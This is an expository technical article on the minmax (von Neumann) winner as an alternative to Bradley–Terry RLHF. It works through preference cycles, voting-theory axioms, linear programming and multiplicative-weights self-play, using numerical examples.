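# Computing the Minmax Winner for Language Model Alignment

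## Background: responses, pairwise comparisons and a worked example

One stage of training a language model uses comparisons. A person, or another model, reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one, and training then shifts the model towards the kind of answer that wins. The usual method turns the comparisons into a score for every answer and pushes the model towards high scores. A rival method skips the scores and looks for the minmax winner, a way of answering that no other way of answering beats more than half the time. The idea comes from voting theory and is decades older than language models. Finding the minmax winner takes a few lines of arithmetic when there are three answers, but it is hard for a language model, which has more possible answers than any computer could list.

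### Prompts, responses and policies

A *prompt* is the text a user gives to a language model, and a *response* is one complete output. The model builds the response from tokens, which are words or parts of words ("learning" may be one token, or "learn" and "-ing" two). At each step, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the tokens so far, and draws the next token at random according to those probabilities. The probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens at each step, as Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) explain in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*. A language model therefore defines a probability distribution over responses for each prompt. This distribution is called a *policy*, written π, and π(y) is the probability of response y. The same prompt can produce different responses because each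 response is a separate draw from the policy.

Training changes the policy, sometimes drastically. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives two models the same unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. Llama 3.1 405B Base, which has been trained only to continue internet text, gives the name and then produces jumbled web fragments about executive orders and calendar years. Tülu 3 405B, which has been through the later training stages, answers in two sentences and stops. Lambert divides those later stages into imitation of good example answers, training on preferences, and reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer. Comparisons are used in the second of these, mainly for tone, style and judgement, where there is no reference answer to check against.

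### Why judges compare

In an example from Zeng and colleagues, a student asks how to reply to a professor about a late assignment. One response drafts a polite apology with a new deadline. The other advises the student to say that they were busy and that professors have to deal with it. Almost anyone can pick the better response, but far fewer people could say whether the first deserves a seven or an eight out of ten and hold to the same standard a hundred responses later. *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings* (2020), a paper on rating chatbot conversations, argues for comparisons on the grounds that they don't need a constant standard, as absolute ratings do.

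Models that act as judges also tend to do better when they compare texts than when they give them marks. In *QuRating* (2024), GPT-3.5-turbo assessed the writing style of a set of documents, once with marks from 1 to 10 and once by choosing within every pair. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the ordering from pairwise choices matched the researchers' own at 0.79, compared with 0.61 for the ordering from marks.

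The *judge* supplies the verdicts and can be one person, a population, or a trained model. The *preference function* P(y ≻ y') is the probability that the judge prefers response y to response y', with P(y ≻ y') + P(y' ≻ y) = 1. For a population, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, interpret it as the probability that a randomly drawn annotator prefers y. The preference function doesn't measure how strongly anyone feels. Its value can be 0.5 both when a population is indifferent and when it is evenly split between two camps with strong preferences.

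We can compare policies in the same way. The *win rate* P(π ≻ π') is the probability that the judge prefers a response drawn from π to one drawn from π'.

A trained judge only estimates P, and the estimate can be poor. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) put the same 29 pairs of responses to two small OpenAI models fifty times each. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts went against the judge's own majority, and one of the models favoured whichever response came first on 72% of the questions. Yagubyan deliberately chose closely matched pairs, so these figures describe a hard case. The flipping itself is manageable, since P is a probability and can be estimated from repeated verdicts. The order effect is a bigger problem because it breaks the rule that the probabilities for the two directions add up to one. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that reversing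 the order failed to reverse the verdict 25% of the time for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite and 76% for the much weaker Llama3-8B-Instruct. The usual remedy is to ask in both orders and average the results.

### The standard recipe

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from a model that can already follow instructions, collects comparisons between responses, and then uses those comparisons in two ways.

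First it fits scores. The *Bradley–Terry model* assumes that each response y has a score r(y) and that only the difference between two scores matters:

P(y ≻ y') = σ(r(y) − r(y')), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

Two responses with equal scores each have an even chance of winning. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scored response a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. Fitting means choosing the scores that make the recorded verdicts as probable as possible. In practice, a neural network called the reward model computes the score from the text, so it can also score responses that no judge has seen.

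Next it trains the policy to earn high scores without straying too far from a fixed starting point, the *reference policy* π_ref, which is usually the instruction-following model from before. The objective is to maximise

(average score of responses drawn from π) − β · KL(π‖π_ref),

where β sets the price of straying. *KL divergence* measures how far one distribution lies from another. For each response, take the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, then average under the first distribution: KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ π(y) ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)). Suppose there are only two responses, the reference policy gives each a probability of 0.5, and the new policy gives them 0.9 and 0.1:

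KL(π‖π_ref) = 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.5)
= 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368

It is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. It isn't symmetric, since swapping the two distributions in the same example gives 0.511.

The penalty is included because the scores only approximate what people want. A high score may mean little for a response unlike those the judges compared, and Lambert lists over-optimisation of the score among the method's ongoing problems. The objective has an exact solution, π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β), which weights each response's reference probability by a factor that grows with its score. As β shrinks, the policy concentrates on the response with the highest score.

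### Majorities that go in a circle

All of this assumes that one score per response can represent the judge's preferences, and sometimes it can't. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) gives about the smallest example, with three people and three responses. In the version used here, the people are three equal groups and the responses are called terse, friendly and thorough. From best to worst, the first group ranks them terse, friendly, thorough; the second ranks them friendly, thorough, terse; and the third ranks them thorough, terse, friendly. Each group's ranking is consistent, yet two groups out of three prefer terse to friendly, two prefer friendly to thorough, and two prefer thorough to terse. Whichever response the model gives, a two-thirds majority would prefer a particular other one. This is called a *majority cycle*, or Condorcet cycle.

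A single judge can also produce a cycle. This can happen when three criteria take the place of the three groups and the judge chooses whichever response does better on two of the three. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) similarly traces cycles in human preferences to different attributes deciding different comparisons. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) proposes a similar explanation for language models, treating their circular choices as a blend of several consistent orderings rather than as noise around one. How often cycles occur in real preference data is disputed.

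No assignment of scores can reproduce a cycle. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the majority for terse over friendly requires r(terse) > r(friendly), the second majority requires r(friendly) > r(thorough), and the third requires r(thorough) > r(terse), so r(terse) would have to exceed itself. Using a bigger reward model, more data, or another curve in place of σ doesn't help, as long as the response with the higher score is still the one more likely to be preferred.

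### Three responses, A, B and C

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C, with P(A ≻ B) = 0.8, P(B ≻ C) = 0.7 and P(C ≻ A) = 0.6. The table gives the probability that the row response beats the column response.

| | A | B | C | Average against the other two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.45 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.45 |

The numbers are illustrative, and they are slightly more circular than a population of people with fixed rankings could produce. Anyone with a fixed ranking agrees with at most two of the three statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", so across such a population the three probabilities sum to at most 2. Here they sum to 2.1. If every judge gives fixed verdicts, at least one in ten must agree with all three statements, which is a circular preference.

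Suppose we fit Bradley–Terry scores to these preferences, with every pair sampled equally often. Setting the derivative of the fitting loss to zero shows that, at the best fit, each response's average win probability under the model equals its true average. A higher score always means a higher average under the model, so the scores must rank the responses by their true average win rate. Halpern and colleagues prove this and trace the identity behind it back to Zermelo. Voting theorists call this ranking rule the Borda count, and *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) uses the same result to argue that RLHF behaves like a Borda election.

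A therefore ranks first, and B and C tie, each scoring ln 1.5 (about 0.405) below A. The model predicts that A beats B 60% of the time, that A beats C 60% of the time, and that B and C are even. These predictions give each response the correct average win rate, but all three pairwise probabilities are wrong, and C actually beats A more often than it loses.

Suppose we train a policy to maximise the score, starting from a reference policy that gives each response probability one third. With β = 1, the trained policy answers A 43% of the time. This rises to 97% with β = 0.1 and to 100% with no penalty. A competitor that always answers C would beat the policy that always answers A in 60% of comparisons, even though C is tied for the lowest score.

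A is a defensible choice because it has the best average by a wide margin. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favouring broad acceptability over victory in particular contests, which is a reasonable goal for an assistant. But the average depends on which responses A is compared with. Suppose the sampled responses are 60% C and 20% each of A and B, perhaps because the model that generated them produces C most often. Against a random draw from that mixture, A wins 50% of the time, B 56% and C 48%, counting a response drawn against itself as a tie. The fitted scores now rank B first, although the judges' preferences haven't changed. Munos and colleagues prove more generally that whenever the Bradley–Terry model can't fit the preferences exactly, the best-fitting scores depend on which responses were in the sample. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) gives the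 same warning about its own proof that the two rankings agree, which requires equal numbers of votes on every pair.

According to Halpern and colleagues, many developers record only the majority verdict for each pair and discard the margin as noise. A, B and C each win one contest and lose one, so without the margins in the table, all three get the same score and maximising it does not favour any of them.

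Average score and win rate can also favor different policies when preferences contain no cycle. Munos and colleagues construct three responses that a Bradley–Terry model describes perfectly, with scores 0, ln 9 and ln 2, and restrict the policy to give the first response twice the probability of the second. The highest average score then comes from mixing only the first two responses (0.73, against 0.69 for always giving the third). However, the third response beats that mixture in 50 comparisons out of 99. The margin is tiny and the restriction is artificial, but a KL penalty also restricts policies, though less strictly, so average score and win rate are different objectives even when the scores are right.

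### Too many responses to list

With three responses, the whole game fits in a table with nine entries, and a search for the policy that nothing beats can use every one of them. For a language model, the table would be far too large to write out, because it would need an entry for every pair of possible responses. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000^200 possible responses of exactly 200 tokens, the length of a couple of short paragraphs. That number has 940 digits, and its natural logarithm is 200 × ln 50,000, or about 2,164. Nearly all of these strings are gibberish, but the rest are still far too many to list. Real vocabularies can be larger (Llama 3 has 128,000 tokens), and real responses can be longer.

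Standard RLHF has the same problem. Zeng and colleagues note that neither the average score nor the KL term in its objective can be computed exactly, because there is no way to sum over all responses. Trainers sample instead, which works tolerably well because both quantities are averages over the policy's own output and can be estimated from a few thousand samples. But the claim that no response beats the policy more than half the time depends on the strongest opponent, which may be a response that the policy almost never produces and no judge has ever read.

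## The minmax winner in voting theory and its exact computation (1965 to 2015)

Voting theorists have known about circular majorities since the eighteenth century. In 1965 the French mathematician Germain Kreweras proposed a remedy that works in every case, which is to choose the winner by a lottery over the candidates, with odds set so that no candidate and no other lottery would beat it on average. Fishburn (1984) reached the idea independently in *Probabilistic Social Choice Based on Simple Voting Comparisons*. His procedure uses paired comparisons from the ballots to build a lottery that society likes at least as much as any other, then draws the winner from it.

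Political scientists (1992), economists (1993), mathematicians (1995) and computer scientists (2010) each rediscovered the idea, according to Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015) in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*. Voting theorists call the result a *maximal lottery*. Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015), in *Contextual Dueling Bandits*, wanted to use it for search engines, which can learn which of two rankings a user prefers by mixing both on one page and watching how the user responds. They named it the *von Neumann winner*, after the mathematician whose 1928 theorem guarantees that it exists. Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, call it the "Minimax Winner", and Munos and colleagues call it a Nash equilibrium. All of these are the minmax winner when the candidates are responses and the lottery is a policy.

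### The game and its equilibrium

Two players play a game on one prompt with a finite list of n responses. Each chooses a policy without seeing the other's choice. Each then draws a response from their own policy, and the judge picks the better response. The first player's payoff is the win rate P(π ≻ π') and the second player's is 1 − P(π ≻ π'), so whatever one player gains the other loses. The game is also symmetric, because both players have the same moves and swapping their policies swaps their payoffs. An *equilibrium* is a pair of policies where neither player can raise their own win rate by changing only their own policy.

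1. *An equilibrium exists.* Von Neumann's theorem says that, for any finite table of payoffs,

   max_π min_π' P(π ≻ π') = min_π' max_π P(π ≻ π').

The left side is the highest win rate the first player can guarantee, and the right side is the lowest ceiling the second player can impose on it. Their common number, v, is the *value* of the game. If π₁ achieves the guarantee and π₂ achieves the ceiling, then π₁ wins at least v of the time against every opponent, and no opponent wins more than v of the time against π₂. When π₁ plays π₂, it therefore wins exactly v of the time, and neither player gains by switching.

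2. *The value is 1/2.* Since P(π ≻ π') = 1 − P(π' ≻ π), the left side equals 1 − min_π max_π' P(π' ≻ π). That is 1 − v, so v = 1 − v.

3. *Both players can use the same policy.* π₁ wins at least half the time against every policy, so no policy beats it more than half the time. The second player needs nothing more than that, so both can play π₁.

Von Neumann's theorem covers every finite two-player zero-sum game, but for preference games there is also a direct argument that a minmax winner exists. The *margin* of y over y' is m(y, y') = 2P(y ≻ y') − 1, the chance of winning minus the chance of losing. Each policy's average margins against the n responses are the coordinates of a point in n-dimensional space. The points for all policies form a closed, convex region, and a minmax winner is a policy whose point has no negative coordinate. If no such policy existed, a flat surface would separate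 the region from the set of all points without negative coordinates. The direction perpendicular to that surface, pointing towards the set of points without negative coordinates, has no negative components, so it can be scaled to give a policy w. Every policy would then have a negative average margin against w. But w has a margin of zero against itself, which is a contradiction.

A minmax winner therefore ties with every response that it ever gives, which makes winners easy to calculate. Its win rate against itself is 1/2, and this is an average of its win rates against those responses. None of those win rates is below 1/2, so all of them equal 1/2.

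### One response or a mixture

In voting theory, a *Condorcet winner* is a response that beats each of the others more than half the time. If one exists, always giving it is the only minmax winner, because any other policy loses to it more often than it wins whenever that policy gives a different response. A policy that always gives y can be a minmax winner only if y beats or ties every other response. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, conclude that, when no pair is exactly tied, the minmax winner is a single response if a Condorcet winner exists and a mixture otherwise. The mixture needs at least three responses, because if it had only two, one would beat the other, and an opponent who always gave the better one would win more often than it lost.

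The minmax winner doesn't have to mix responses just because some of them form a majority cycle. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, three responses beat each other in a cycle, but a fourth beats them 53%, 52% and 51% of the time. The minmax winner always gives the fourth response, however narrow its majorities.

When there is no Condorcet winner, the *Smith set* still narrows down the candidates. It is the smallest non-empty set of responses whose members each beat every response outside it. Liu and colleagues prove that, without ties, a minmax winner never gives a response from outside the Smith set. A policy that gives outside responses with probability q > 0 loses to a copy of itself that drops those responses and rescales the rest. The two win equally often when the original gives a response from the Smith set, but the original loses more often than it wins in the remaining fraction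 q. (If q is 1, any member of the Smith set beats it.) A minmax winner can still leave out some members of the Smith set. Liu and colleagues give an example of four responses that form a single cycle, in which the unique winner gives three of them a third of the time each and never gives the fourth. The fourth beats one of the three in two comparisons out of three, but wins only four in nine against the mixture.

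Mixtures tend to include few alternatives in simulated elections. Brandl and colleagues simulated 15 voters whose preferences follow a spatial model common in political science, and found a Condorcet winner 98% of the time with three alternatives and 59% with fifty. In related simulations with up to 30 alternatives, maximal lotteries gave positive probability to fewer than four of them on average. Liu and colleagues prove that the chance of a Condorcet winner falls to zero as the list of responses grows, if a fixed number of judges draw their rankings independently from a standard random model. With three judges, the chance shrinks roughly like 1/√n, where n is the length of the list. The model lets some responses be better than others only by a bounded factor, and a long enough list outweighs any fixed advantage. The result therefore gives little information about a list of ten responses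 where one is plainly the best.

### The formula for a three-response cycle

In the running example, the margins are m(A, B) = 0.6, m(B, C) = 0.4 and m(C, A) = 0.2. No response beats both of the others, so the winner must mix all three, and it must tie with each of them. If a, b and c are the three probabilities, then

against A: −b · m(A, B) + c · m(C, A) = 0
against B: a · m(A, B) − c · m(B, C) = 0
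against C: −a · m(C, A) + b · m(B, C) = 0

The solution is a : b : c = m(B, C) : m(C, A) : m(A, B). Each response gets a weight equal to the margin between the other two. Here the weights are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.6, and dividing by their sum of 1.2 gives A one third, B one sixth and C one half. The win rates of this policy are

against A: 1/3 × 0.5 + 1/6 × 0.2 + 1/2 × 0.6 = 0.5
against B: 1/3 × 0.8 + 1/6 × 0.5 + 1/2 × 0.3 = 0.5
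against C: 1/3 × 0.4 + 1/6 × 0.7 + 1/2 × 0.5 = 0.5

C has the largest share even though it ties for the lowest average. A's high average comes mostly from beating B by a wide margin, and C is the response that beats A.

The formula can also behave oddly, lowering A's share when the judges come to prefer A more strongly. Suppose P(A ≻ B) rises from 0.8 to 0.9 while P(A ≻ C) stays the same. The weights become 0.4, 0.2 and 0.8, so A's share falls from 33% to 29%. The extra probability goes to C, which beats A, to offset A's larger advantage over B.

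Kreweras's original rule would have given a different answer. Brandl and Brandt (2026) note in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* that his version was majoritarian, so only who won each contest mattered. For any cycle of three responses, the lottery therefore gives each response one third. Fishburn's definition covered both versions. Brandl, Brandt and Stricker warn in *An Analytical and Experimental Comparison of Maximal Lottery Schemes* that people often ignore the difference. It matters for training because a dataset that keeps only the majority verdict for each pair is enough to compute Kreweras's lottery but not the minmax winner as defined here.

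### The duality gap

We need a way to measure how far other policies are from winning. For any pair of policies, the *duality gap* is the most that any opponent could win against the second policy, minus the least that the first policy could win against any opponent:

gap(π, π') = max_ρ P(ρ ≻ π') − min_ρ P(π ≻ ρ).

The first term is never below 1/2 and the second is never above it, so the gap is zero only when both policies are minmax winners. To grade a single policy, set π' = π. The lowest win rate of π is one minus the highest win rate against it, and so

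gap(π) = max_ρ P(ρ ≻ π) − (1 − max_ρ P(ρ ≻ π)) = 2 · max_ρ P(ρ ≻ π) − 1.

The search over opponents can also skip mixtures. The win rate of ρ is an average over the responses in ρ, and an average can't exceed its largest term, so the strongest opponent can always be a single response. This leaves

gap(π) = 2 · max_y P(y ≻ π) − 1,

which requires n win rates and no search over policies. It is the strongest opponent's chance of winning minus its chance of losing. Dudík and colleagues use the same scale when they define an ε-approximate von Neumann winner as a policy that wins at least 1/2 − ε/2 of the time against every other, which is a gap of at most ε.

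| Policy | Strongest opponent | Opponent's win rate | Duality gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | C | 0.600 | 0.200 |
| Always B | A | 0.800 | 0.600 |
| Always C | B | 0.700 | 0.400 |
| Uniform | A | 0.567 | 0.133 |
| Trained on scores, β = 1 | A | 0.557 | 0.114 |
| A 1/3, B 1/6, C 1/2 | all three tie | 0.500 | 0 |

Choosing at random does better here than always giving the response with the best average. The policy trained on Bradley–Terry scores does slightly better than random choice when the penalty for leaving the uniform reference policy is fairly strong (β = 1). Its gap is smallest, at 0.067, when β is about 0.29 and it gives A two thirds of the time. No value of β brings the gap to zero, because the fitted scores of B and C are equal and the trained policy therefore always gives them equal probability, while the minmax winner gives C three times as often as B.

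### Copeland and Simpson–Kramer

The *Copeland rule* and the *Borda count*, two older voting rules, are easy to confuse with the minmax winner. The Copeland rule elects the option that wins the most pairwise contests. A, B and C win one each, so it returns a three-way tie. In a four-option example from Swamy and colleagues, two options tie for the Copeland win, while the minmax winner mixes three options equally. They also compare reward-model training to a Copeland election, but their formula adds up margins, which makes it the Borda count. Bradley–Terry fitting follows the Borda count when judges compare every pair equally often. The Copeland rule and the Borda count agree in their example because every contest there is either unanimous or tied.

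The *Simpson–Kramer method* is often called "minimax", which causes most of the confusion with the minmax winner. It elects the option whose lowest pairwise win rate is highest. A's lowest win rate is 0.4, B's is 0.2 and C's is 0.3, so Simpson–Kramer elects A. The method solves max_y min_y' P(y ≻ y') over single responses, while the minmax winner solves max_π min_π' P(π ≻ π') over policies. Allowing mixtures of responses raises the guaranteed win rate in this example from 0.4 to 0.5. Swamy and colleagues cite Simpson and Kramer alongside Kreweras and Fishburn as sources for the Minimax Winner, although Simpson and Kramer describe a rule that picks one option.

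Simpson–Kramer and the minmax winner can disagree badly. In the earlier example, the terse, friendly and thorough responses each lose to one of the others by two to one. If we add a vague response that 45% of every group rank first and 55% rank last, it loses to each of the other three by 45 to 55. Simpson–Kramer elects the vague response, even though it is the only one that loses every contest, because its worst result is 45% and the others' is 33%. The minmax winner gives each of the other three a third of the time and never gives the vague one.

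### The axioms that single it out

Voting theorists usually judge a rule by axioms about how its choices should behave when the voters or the options change. *Population-consistency* requires that if two separate electorates would both accept a lottery, the combined electorate should accept it too. The minmax winner satisfies this axiom because the combined electorate's margins are a weighted average of the two groups' margins, so a lottery with no negative margin in either group has none in the combined electorate.

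*Independence of clones*, also called cloning-consistency, requires that adding clones of one response not change the probability of any other. Responses are clones if every judge ranks them next to each other, as might happen with two wordings of the same answer. If we add a reworded copy of C that ties with C and performs exactly as C does against A and B, the Copeland rule elects B, which now has two wins. With a second copy, the Borda count also elects B, just as B ranked first when 60% of the sampled responses were C. The minmax winner still gives A one third and B one sixth, and C and its copies share the remaining half. Dudík and colleagues consider this property crucial in their setting because a large collection of policies can contain many that behave identically. Simpson–Kramer also fails this requirement, since it would have elected the terse response in a contest between only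 the terse and vague ones.

*Composition-consistency* also requires clones to share their probability in the same proportions as if they were the only options. Brandl and colleagues prove that maximal lotteries are the only rule that satisfies both population-consistency and composition-consistency. Random dictatorship, which picks a voter at random and takes that voter's favourite, is population-consistent but not composition-consistent. Cubing every margin before solving the game gives a rule that is composition-consistent but not population-consistent.

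The theorem also explains why the rule must involve chance. Brandl and Brandt prove that no deterministic rule can satisfy both population-consistency and independence of clones, given the mild background conditions below. Among the older rules, the Borda count is population-consistent but can pass over a Condorcet winner. A 1978 result shows that no deterministic rule combines population-consistency with *Condorcet consistency*, the property of always electing a Condorcet winner when there is one. Maximal lotteries have both properties, and Brandl and colleagues describe their theorem as one possible resolution of the eighteenth-century dispute between Borda and Condorcet.

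The original proof treated an electorate as a set of proportions. Brandl and Brandt redo it for a finite number of voters, with four background conditions:

- copying the whole electorate changes nothing;
- a lone voter with two options doesn't get the worse one for certain;
- a group can't overrule an electorate that vastly outnumbers it, though it may break a tie;
- whenever the rule returns more than one lottery, some additional voter can reduce it to one.

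They also need an unlimited supply of possible options. With a fixed pool of four or more options, other rules can satisfy both axioms, though every lottery such a rule returns is at least approximately maximal. The theorem is therefore a strong argument that the minmax winner is the natural rule with these properties, but it doesn't quite prove that it is the only one when the pool is fixed.

Condorcet consistency and respect for the Smith set are much less demanding. In *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025) replace each probability P in the game with a transformed value Ψ(P) and ask which transformations preserve each property. Assuming no ties, Condorcet consistency requires only that probabilities below 1/2 have a lower payoff than a tie and that probabilities above 1/2 have at least the payoff of a tie. A continuous transformation that keeps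 every solution inside the Smith set must also treat wins and losses symmetrically, meaning Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) = 2Ψ(1/2). Cubing the margins satisfies both conditions. A learned judge that gets every majority right but every margin wrong will still lead to the correct Condorcet winner if there is one, but in a cycle it can lead to the wrong mixture.

Maximal lotteries also do well in broader comparisons. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023), which applies voting rules to the ranking of AI agents, finds that maximal lotteries satisfy every consistency property it considers. In *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences*, Brandt shows a table of eleven voting paradoxes from work by Dan Felsenthal. Plurality, Borda, Schulze, instant-runoff and two-round voting each suffer from at least three of them, while maximal lotteries suffer from none, with a qualification on the paradox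 of additional support, where gaining support hurts an option. The fall in A's share when P(A ≻ B) rose is an example of this paradox.

Maximal lotteries don't guarantee honest voting either. According to Brandl and colleagues, random dictatorship is the only rule that never rewards a false ballot and never elects an option when every voter prefers the same alternative to it. Maximal lotteries never elect such an option, so they must sometimes reward a false ballot, although nobody can manipulate them when a Condorcet winner exists.

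### The linear program and its cost

Beyond three responses, we can find the winner by *linear programming*, which maximises a weighted sum of unknowns subject to linear constraints. The unknowns are the probability of each response and a guaranteed win rate v:

maximise v
subject to Σ_y π(y) · P(y ≻ y') ≥ v for every response y',
Σ_y π(y) = 1, and π(y) ≥ 0 for every y.

For A, B and C, with probabilities a, b and c, the constraints on the win rate are

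0.5a + 0.2b + 0.6c ≥ v
0.8a + 0.5b + 0.3c ≥ v
0.4a + 0.7b + 0.5c ≥ v

We know that the best possible v is 1/2. Since the probabilities sum to one, we can write this as v = 0.5(a + b + c), and the constraints simplify to c ≥ 3b, 3a ≥ 2c and 2b ≥ a. Chaining them gives a ≥ (2/3)c ≥ 2b ≥ a, so all of these must be equal. Then a = 2b and c = 3b, so the probabilities sum to 6b and b = 1/6. The winner is therefore unique, and the program returns the same policy as the formula.

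The minmax winner isn't always unique. In one example with four responses, A beats B and C with probability 0.6 each, D beats A with 0.7, B beats C and D with 0.55 each, and C beats D with 0.65. No pair is tied, but the uniform policy is a minmax winner, and so is the policy that gives A, B and D probabilities of 1/7, 4/7 and 2/7. A solver will return one of the winners, but the program doesn't determine which.

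Brandl and colleagues show that such cases are negligibly rare. They also cite a theorem by the economists Laffond, Laslier and Le Breton (1997), which implies that an odd number of voters with fixed rankings always produces exactly one maximal lottery. A parity argument shows why. With an odd number of voters, every margin between two different responses, counted in votes, is an odd whole number. The theory of linear programming guarantees a winner that gives positive probability to every response it ties with. Let k be the number of these responses. Any other winner can use only these k responses and must tie with each of them, so all winners solve the same k linear equations. The coefficients of those equations form a table with zeros on the diagonal and odd numbers elsewhere. If k were even, the determinant of this table would be odd and therefore not zero, so the only solution would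 give every response probability zero, which is impossible because probabilities must sum to one. So k is odd. Removing one response leaves a table of even size, whose determinant is therefore not zero. This fixes the ratios between the probabilities, so there is only one winner, and it mixes an odd number of responses.

Solving the program takes little computation for short lists, and a laptop can easily handle a thousand responses. The program has one unknown per response plus v. The interior-point methods that solvers commonly use do on the order of n³ operations per step for n responses, typically over a few dozen steps, so doubling the list multiplies the arithmetic by about eight.

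Filling in the table takes more work because n responses form n(n − 1)/2 pairs to judge, which is 45 pairs for ten responses, 4,950 for a hundred and 499,500 for a thousand. Judging each pair in both orders doubles the number of verdicts, and estimating each probability from repeated verdicts multiplies it again.

Every prompt also has its own table, and if the policy can answer each prompt independently, we can solve the prompts one at a time. Dudík and colleagues consider the harder case, in which the learner must choose from a restricted collection of policies, each of which fixes an action for every context (for a language model, a response for every prompt). They treat each policy as one move in a larger game whose payoff is the average win rate over contexts. The von Neumann winner of that game is a mixture of policies that on average does at least as well as any policy in the collection,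 though it may lose on particular prompts.

The table now has a row for every policy, and none of the paper's three algorithms writes it out. One runs two copies of a no-regret learner (a method whose average performance approaches that of the best fixed choice in hindsight) against each other, and still needs time and memory proportional to the number of policies. The other two only approximate the winner, but they need time and memory that grow with the logarithm of that number, provided that a separate routine can find the best policy for any given set of costs. For 200-token responses to a single prompt, that logarithm is about 2,164.

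## Finding the winner by self-play (1999 to early 2024)

A linear program needs the whole table of preference probabilities. Freund and Schapire (1996), in *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting*, point out that a player may not know the table, that the table may be too large for a linear program, and that a player may be able to do better against a weak opponent than the equilibrium policy would. They propose playing the game many times and shifting after each round towards the actions that would have done well. If both players learn this way, the average of the policies they have used approaches the minmax winner. Freund and Schapire developed the method further in *Adaptive Game Playing Using Multiplicative Weights* (1999), which later work on language models builds on.

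Learning an equilibrium through repeated play is an older idea. In *fictitious play*, each player assumes that the opponent will give each response as often as in the past, and always gives the single best reply. A randomised variant favours good replies instead of always giving the best one. According to the survey *The Multiplicative Weights Update Method*, Grigoriadis and Khachiyan showed in 1995 that this variant solves two-player zero-sum games efficiently, and it is the same algorithm as Freund and Schapire's.

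### Regret

Suppose a player answers A in ten games against an opponent who always answers C. A beats C 40% of the time, so the player wins four games on average. Always answering B would have won seven. The difference of three games is the player's *regret*, which measures how much worse a sequence of choices did than the best single fixed choice in hindsight. If the player uses policies π₁, …, π_T over T rounds and the opponent uses π'₁, …, π'_T, then

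Regret(T) = max_y Σ_t P(y ≻ π'_t) − Σ_t P(π_t ≻ π'_t).

The comparison keeps the opponent's policies as they were, even if the opponent would have reacted differently to a different choice. Low regret also doesn't require winning often. Nobody can win more than half the time against the minmax winner, so a player who wins exactly half the time against it has no regret.

A *no-regret algorithm* guarantees that Regret(T)/T shrinks to zero as T grows, whatever the opponent does. Freund and Schapire's guarantee holds even when the opponent sees the player's policy for the round before replying.

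### The multiplicative weights update

Their algorithm starts with a policy π₁ that gives every response some probability. After each round, it multiplies the probability of each response by a factor that grows with that response's win rate against the opponent, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one:

π_{t+1}(y) = π_t(y) · exp(η · P(y ≻ π'_t)) / Z_t.

Here η > 0 is the step size and Z_t is the sum that does the rescaling. (Freund and Schapire write the rule in terms of losses instead of wins, which comes to the same thing.)

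The regret bound takes three steps.

1. Applying the update T times multiplies the starting probability of y by exp(η Σ_t P(y ≻ π'_t)) and divides it by Z₁ · Z₂ · … · Z_T. The result is a probability, so it can't exceed one. Taking logarithms gives

   η Σ_t P(y ≻ π'_t) ≤ ln(1/π₁(y)) + Σ_t ln Z_t.

2. Z_t is the average of exp(η · P(y ≻ π'_t)) over responses drawn from π_t. Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality for quantities between 0 and 1, gives

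   ln Z_t ≤ η · P(π_t ≻ π'_t) + η²/8.

3. Combining these inequalities and dividing by η gives, if π₁ is uniform over n responses,

   Regret(T) ≤ (ln n)/η + ηT/8.

Lowering η makes the player adapt more slowly, which increases the first term, but it also reduces overreaction, which shrinks the second. The bound is smallest at η = √(8 ln n / T), where regret is at most √(T ln n / 2), so regret per round falls like 1/√T. Freund and Schapire's bound, √(2 ln n / T) + (ln n)/T per round, has the same form but is about twice as large.

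### Two players who both have low regret

Suppose two players each run a no-regret algorithm for T rounds, and let π̄ and π̄' be the averages of their policies over those rounds. Drawing a response from π̄ means picking one of the T rounds at random and drawing from the first player's policy in that round. The win rate of any fixed response against π̄' is its average win rate against the second player's policies π'₁, …, π'_T.

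Adding the two players' regrets removes their actual results from the sum, because their win rates in each round add up to one. What remains, after dividing by T, is

(Regret₁(T) + Regret₂(T)) / T = max_ρ P(ρ ≻ π̄') − min_ρ P(π̄ ≻ ρ).

The right-hand side is the duality gap of the pair (π̄, π̄'). Since the left-hand side shrinks to zero, so does the gap, and both averages approach minmax winners. Freund and Schapire give a short new proof of von Neumann's theorem using a similar argument, in which one player learns and the other always makes the most damaging reply.

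### One player is enough

Training two language models against each other would double the memory needed, and Swamy and colleagues add that such adversarial training is notoriously unstable with neural networks. They prove that the second model is unnecessary.

Suppose both players start with the same policy and run the same algorithm. In the first round, they face the same opponent, and because the game is symmetric, each response has the same win rate for both of them. Both players therefore make the same update, and by induction their policies are equal in every round. If the algorithm makes random choices, the players can share the random numbers to keep their policies equal. One copy playing against itself thus produces the same policies as the two players would.

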